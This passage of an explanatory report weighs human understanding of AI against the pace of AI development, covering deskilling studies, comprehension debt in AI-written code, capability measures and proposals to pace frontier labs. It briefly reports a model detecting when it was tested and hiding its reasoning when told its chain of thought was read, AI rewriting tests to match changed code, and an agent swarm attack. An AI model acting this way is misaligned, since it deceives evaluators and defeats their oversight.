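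Learning with the software from the start might have a different effect from adopting it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better afterwards than those who trained conventionally, but the study compared only six endoscopists.

None of these studies measured understanding. Spotting polyps is a skill, and a doctor may get slower at it while still knowing why polyps matter and which ones to remove. People can also get better at a task without understanding it better, as the students who built faster wheels did. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closer because it focused on concepts, reading code and finding faults. They gave less weight to remembering how to write code, which matters less once AI writes most of it.

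### Giving up sooner

People could also keep their skill and understanding but become less willing to use them. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but when they had to work alone, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu thinks AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they get less experience working through difficulties.

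Someone who could solve a problem in ten minutes but gives up after two fails for lack of persistence, which mathematics lessons would not fix. Horvitz and West fear a related loss, that people will stop questioning what AI tells them. Liu's trials don't quite show this, since someone who gives up on a hard problem might still challenge an answer that looks wrong.

A weaker sense of responsibility could have the same effect. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students who used ChatGPT regarded 45 per cent of their submitted code as their own, compared with 81 per cent among students who could use Google. More than a third of the ChatGPT users would have named ChatGPT as co-author or main author. In interviews with professional developers for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), one said that "if the code just works, then you just accept it". Others said that knowing their code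 deeply helped them fix it faster when something went wrong.

### Comprehension debt

A company can run for a long time on code its staff don't understand. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) is named for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. Programmers usually notice technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later, because the system becomes slow or awkward to change. Comprehension debt is harder to notice because the code can look tidy and pass every test.

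Osmani blames a change in the relative speed of writing and reviewing code. Before programmers merge a change into a shared system, a colleague normally reviews it, which catches mistakes and teaches the colleague how the system works. Senior engineers used to be able to read code faster than junior engineers could write it, but with AI, a junior engineer can produce code faster than a senior one can properly check it.

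He describes a case reported by the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey. By the seventh week of a project, a team of students could no longer make simple changes to their program without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain their design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together. They would have failed most of the practical tests of understanding on their own program.

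More automatic testing helps, but people can only write tests for faults they have thought of. Osmani gives the example of an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when dragged, which no programmer would think to test for. An AI system may also change a program's behavior and rewrite hundreds of tests to match, and a person then has to judge whether those tests should have changed.

Some companies propose reviewing a written specification instead of the code. But two engineers following the same specification will make different decisions about everything it leaves out. A specification that settled every detail would be roughly as long as the program, so a reviewer would gain little by reading it instead of the code.

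### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

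| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer doubled, though other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues estimate more cautiously that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first adopted the tools, and rose further as they kept using them.

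The percentages understate how much code went unread, because the company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on grew much more slowly than the total, from about 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, and handled the extra work mainly by approving changes without comment.

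Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers later reversed about the same proportion of changes as before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code, so other companies might gain less.

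The figures from He and colleagues show that people had fewer occasions to learn what the new code did. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored, so in many cases the developer who submitted the code may not have worked through it either. The study didn't measure understanding, though, and a reviewer may approve a change without comment after studying it carefully, or comment after misreading it.

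Studies that come closer to measuring understanding have mixed results. He and colleagues cite *More Code, Less Understanding?*, in which Alberto Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that AI weakened developers' understanding of code and their sense of ownership over it. They also cite an experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, in which developers modified code that other people had written with AI and found it no harder to maintain than code written without AI. Comprehension debt might therefore be easy to fix when someone needs to understand one piece of a system, but hard to fix when nobody remembers how hundreds of pieces fit together.

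AI assistance also affects developers unevenly. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied software projects before and after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available. Less experienced contributors wrote more code, and it needed more rework. The experienced developers at the centre of each project, who are the most likely to understand the whole system, reviewed 6.5 per cent more code. They had less time to write their own and produced 19 per cent less of it.

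### Scientists who produce more

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, warned in *Nature* in 2024 that science could go the same way, entering a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less". They considered four jobs that researchers hope to give AI: reading the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing datasets too large for people to analyse themselves, and judging papers and grant applications.

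In each job, they argued, scientists may fall for three illusions. They may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do because an AI system can answer questions about it. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI. And they may think an AI system has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its makers' choices. If most laboratories rely on the same few tools, fewer people will work in ways that reveal what those tools miss.

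Some evidence supports the worry about narrowing. In January 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported on about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and a narrower range of topics doesn't prove that anyone understands those topics less well.

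Some writers see the same tools more favourably. Jeannot says AI systems have the advantage of lacking the confirmation bias that can lead a whole field to overlook a promising idea. Messeri and Crockett call a similar belief about AI an illusion. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had already argued that scientists can learn why something happens from a model they can't see into, as long as independent evidence connects the model to what they are studying. Krenn's group learned a general principle from a design they couldn't at first explain. But they chose to spend time working it out, and Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists who believe they already understand will see no need to.

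Jeannot is more worried about who will be able to do that work later. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may prefer to buy computing power and take on fewer students. The university's output would rise at first. But students learn from their supervisors which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result, and Jeannot doubts that anyone can write all of this down. With fewer students, fewer people would eventually be able to tell when an AI system was wrong.

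Nobody could have observed this yet. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, He and colleagues had 28 months of records, and the Norwegian endoscopists' trial lasted less than four years. A scientist who trains in her twenties may still be teaching others thirty years later, so if universities began to train fewer scientists in 2026, the worst shortage of experienced ones might not come until the 2050s.

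## Comparing the speed of AI with the speed of understanding

How much these gains and losses matter depends on how fast AI is changing. To say that understanding is falling behind, someone has to measure it against AI, and nobody has a unit that suits both.

"Keeping pace" might mean that people understand as large a share of each new model as they did of the one before, or that they explain each new model at least as quickly as earlier ones. Or it might mean only that they foresee dangerous failures in time to prevent them, even if they can explain little else about the model.

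### What the figures for AI measure

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

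Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capabilities index. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, and Epoch puts the recent rise at about 14 points a year. METR and Epoch measure much the same models, but METR's figures curve steeply upwards while Epoch's recent ones follow nearly a straight line, so how fast AI seems to be improving depends partly on the scale used.

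In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This figure is more directly relevant to human understanding, because people learn less from work they don't do.

None of these figures measures complexity. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock became far more accurate when it replaced memorised answers with a few circles, yet the shortest description of it probably got shorter. Greater size can make the description longer. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word as the smallest.

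### Four ways to measure understanding

Researchers could measure the human side in several ways, but they haven't agreed on one.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a model explained | One main meaning for about 70% of sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, against 1.7% on a stricter test in 2023 | Researchers count different things |
| Delay between release and explanation | About five months for selected steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku; twelve years for one neuron in InceptionV1 | Nobody has defined when a model counts as explained |
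| Share of failures predicted in advance | Only indirect: three of four teams found a planted goal, and the fourth could only question the model | A long list of vague warnings would score well |
| Reviewers' hours per result | A few hours to trace one short prompt; nine mathematicians to explain one disproof | Hours also fall when reviewers read less carefully |

The last weakness is real. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its output coped mainly by approving changes without comment, which didn't make the code easier to understand.

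Counting predicted failures would probably be the most useful measure, because it comes closest to testing understanding directly. Before a release, evaluators would write down the failures they expected and how likely each one was. Six months later, someone else would compare the list with what had happened, counting both the failures the evaluators had missed and the predicted failures that hadn't occurred. The Hugging Face attack would have counted as a miss for Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that it surprised her.

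Evaluators would also struggle to reliably predict how a model will behave from tests alone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When evaluators told the model that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning.

### An illustration with invented numbers

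Suppose that people fully understand AI systems at the start, that the systems' complexity then doubles every four months, and that people's understanding doubles every twelve. The four-month figure comes from the time horizons, which measure capability, and the twelve-month figure is made up.

After two years, complexity has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting level, while understanding has doubled twice, to four times its starting level. The ratio of complexity to understanding has therefore grown sixteenfold, and people understand about 6 per cent of the newest system. Researchers would still be right to say they had made great progress, since they would understand four times as much as before.

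The delay also grows. Complexity reaches eight times its starting level after one year, but understanding takes three years to reach that level, so people explain the first year's model two years late and the second year's model four years late. If Horvitz and West are right that the opportunity to understand AI is narrowing, understanding may also take longer than twelve months to double.

Suppose AI tools speed up the study of AI. They would have to make understanding grow three times as fast to stop the ratio from rising, and faster still to bring it down. If AI also doubles the speed of development, understanding would have to grow six times as fast to keep the ratio steady.

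The share of the work that people must still do limits how much AI can speed up the understanding of AI systems. If people must do a third of the work at their old speed, the whole can't go more than three times as fast, however fast the machines are. If they must do half, the limit is twice as fast. AI developers face the same limit, but they can hand more of their work to machines because a new model only has to perform well, whereas people still have to read and understand an explanation.

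The tools might also keep improving. In the next example, understanding doubles once in the first year, and the number of doublings then doubles every year, while AI continues at its old speed.

| Year | Doublings of complexity | Doublings of understanding | Ratio at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | Gap closes after about five months |

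Even in this hopeful case, people spend more than three years with systems they only partly understand. If development sped up in the same way, with 3 doublings in the first year, 6 in the second and 12 in the third, the ratio would pass 16,000 by the end of the third year. Anthropic's 26 per cent figure covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show whether AI helps developers or interpretability researchers more.

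### Proposals to slow AI

If people can't speed up understanding enough, they could slow AI development instead. In the illustration, slowing it to one doubling a year would stop the gap from growing but wouldn't close it. If development stopped after two years, researchers would need another four years to catch up.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter claiming that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't call for a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reads the letter as preparation for coordinating later.

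According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the time would be used to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Understanding how a model works would help with the risks and the oversight, but a company can protect the model from theft without that understanding.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down now. He argues that AI's growing role in building AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and then talks with authoritarian governments.

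According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder would use the time gained in four ways: running companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, interpretability, and more testing. Only interpretability is mainly meant to improve understanding. Careful operations and more testing would be useful even if nobody ever explained a model, so much of his case would also appeal to someone who thinks reliability is enough.

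Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He expects an extra year or two with today's models to reduce the danger greatly. In the illustration, that extra time would multiply understanding by two to four.

According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day"), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before AI crosses each new capability threshold. OpenAI also wants a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. This limit would rise as safety techniques improved.

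Engineers in safety-critical industries make this sort of demonstration with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing models, which includes training, as well as to deploying them.

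Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI had needed a convincing safety case first, that uncertainty should have been enough to stop the release.

A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer might argue that the model will be too weak to do serious harm, and support this with trends from earlier models. It might argue that its safeguards will hold whatever the model tries, and test them by hiring people to attack them. Or it might argue that the model won't try to do harm, which requires knowing how training shapes a model's aims. A safety case therefore requires little understanding while models are weak or well contained, but much more once people have to rely on a model's aims.

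### The case against slowing down

Leaders of AI companies increasingly agree that they may need to slow down, but no company can do so alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for alignment research. A company that stopped for a year to study its best model would probably fall behind, and few people might still be using that model by the end of the year.

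Governments also compete over AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

A slowdown in the United States might slow China as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would probably shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. This weakens the objection, though Chinese developers might do more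 research of their own if they had less to copy.

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of even a short delay. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) replies that companies have barely used the AI they have, and cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025. That is a good answer for office work, but not for a patient whose cure depends on a more capable model.

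Delay may also add little understanding. It helps only if researchers spend the time studying models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest ones. If a company postpones a training run, researchers still have plenty to study, since nobody has fully explained even GPT-2 XL, but they can't yet study the model that people are worried about. If the company trains the model and postpones its release, its own staff can study it but outside researchers can't.

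### What has happened since October

Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. In the illustration, understanding grows by about 8 per cent in six weeks. If Anthropic later returns to its old schedule, researchers will gain that time only once.

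The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff can use the model for safety and security research, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining its next AI model by over six weeks; CEO proposes five principles for regulation") notes that this gives people time to study the new model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

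The waiting period helps understanding more than the other measures do, because it gives researchers time to examine the newest model. But it lasts only two weeks, and METR thought a full investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone could take weeks or months.

Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while the United States negotiates one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's assumption that careful operations and moderate caution will be enough.

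*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluating its most powerful models in September, and that both it and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily check how much they have slowed. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. The independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could confirm when training starts, but they would find it harder to judge whether the company is ready, because Anthropic itself will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough.
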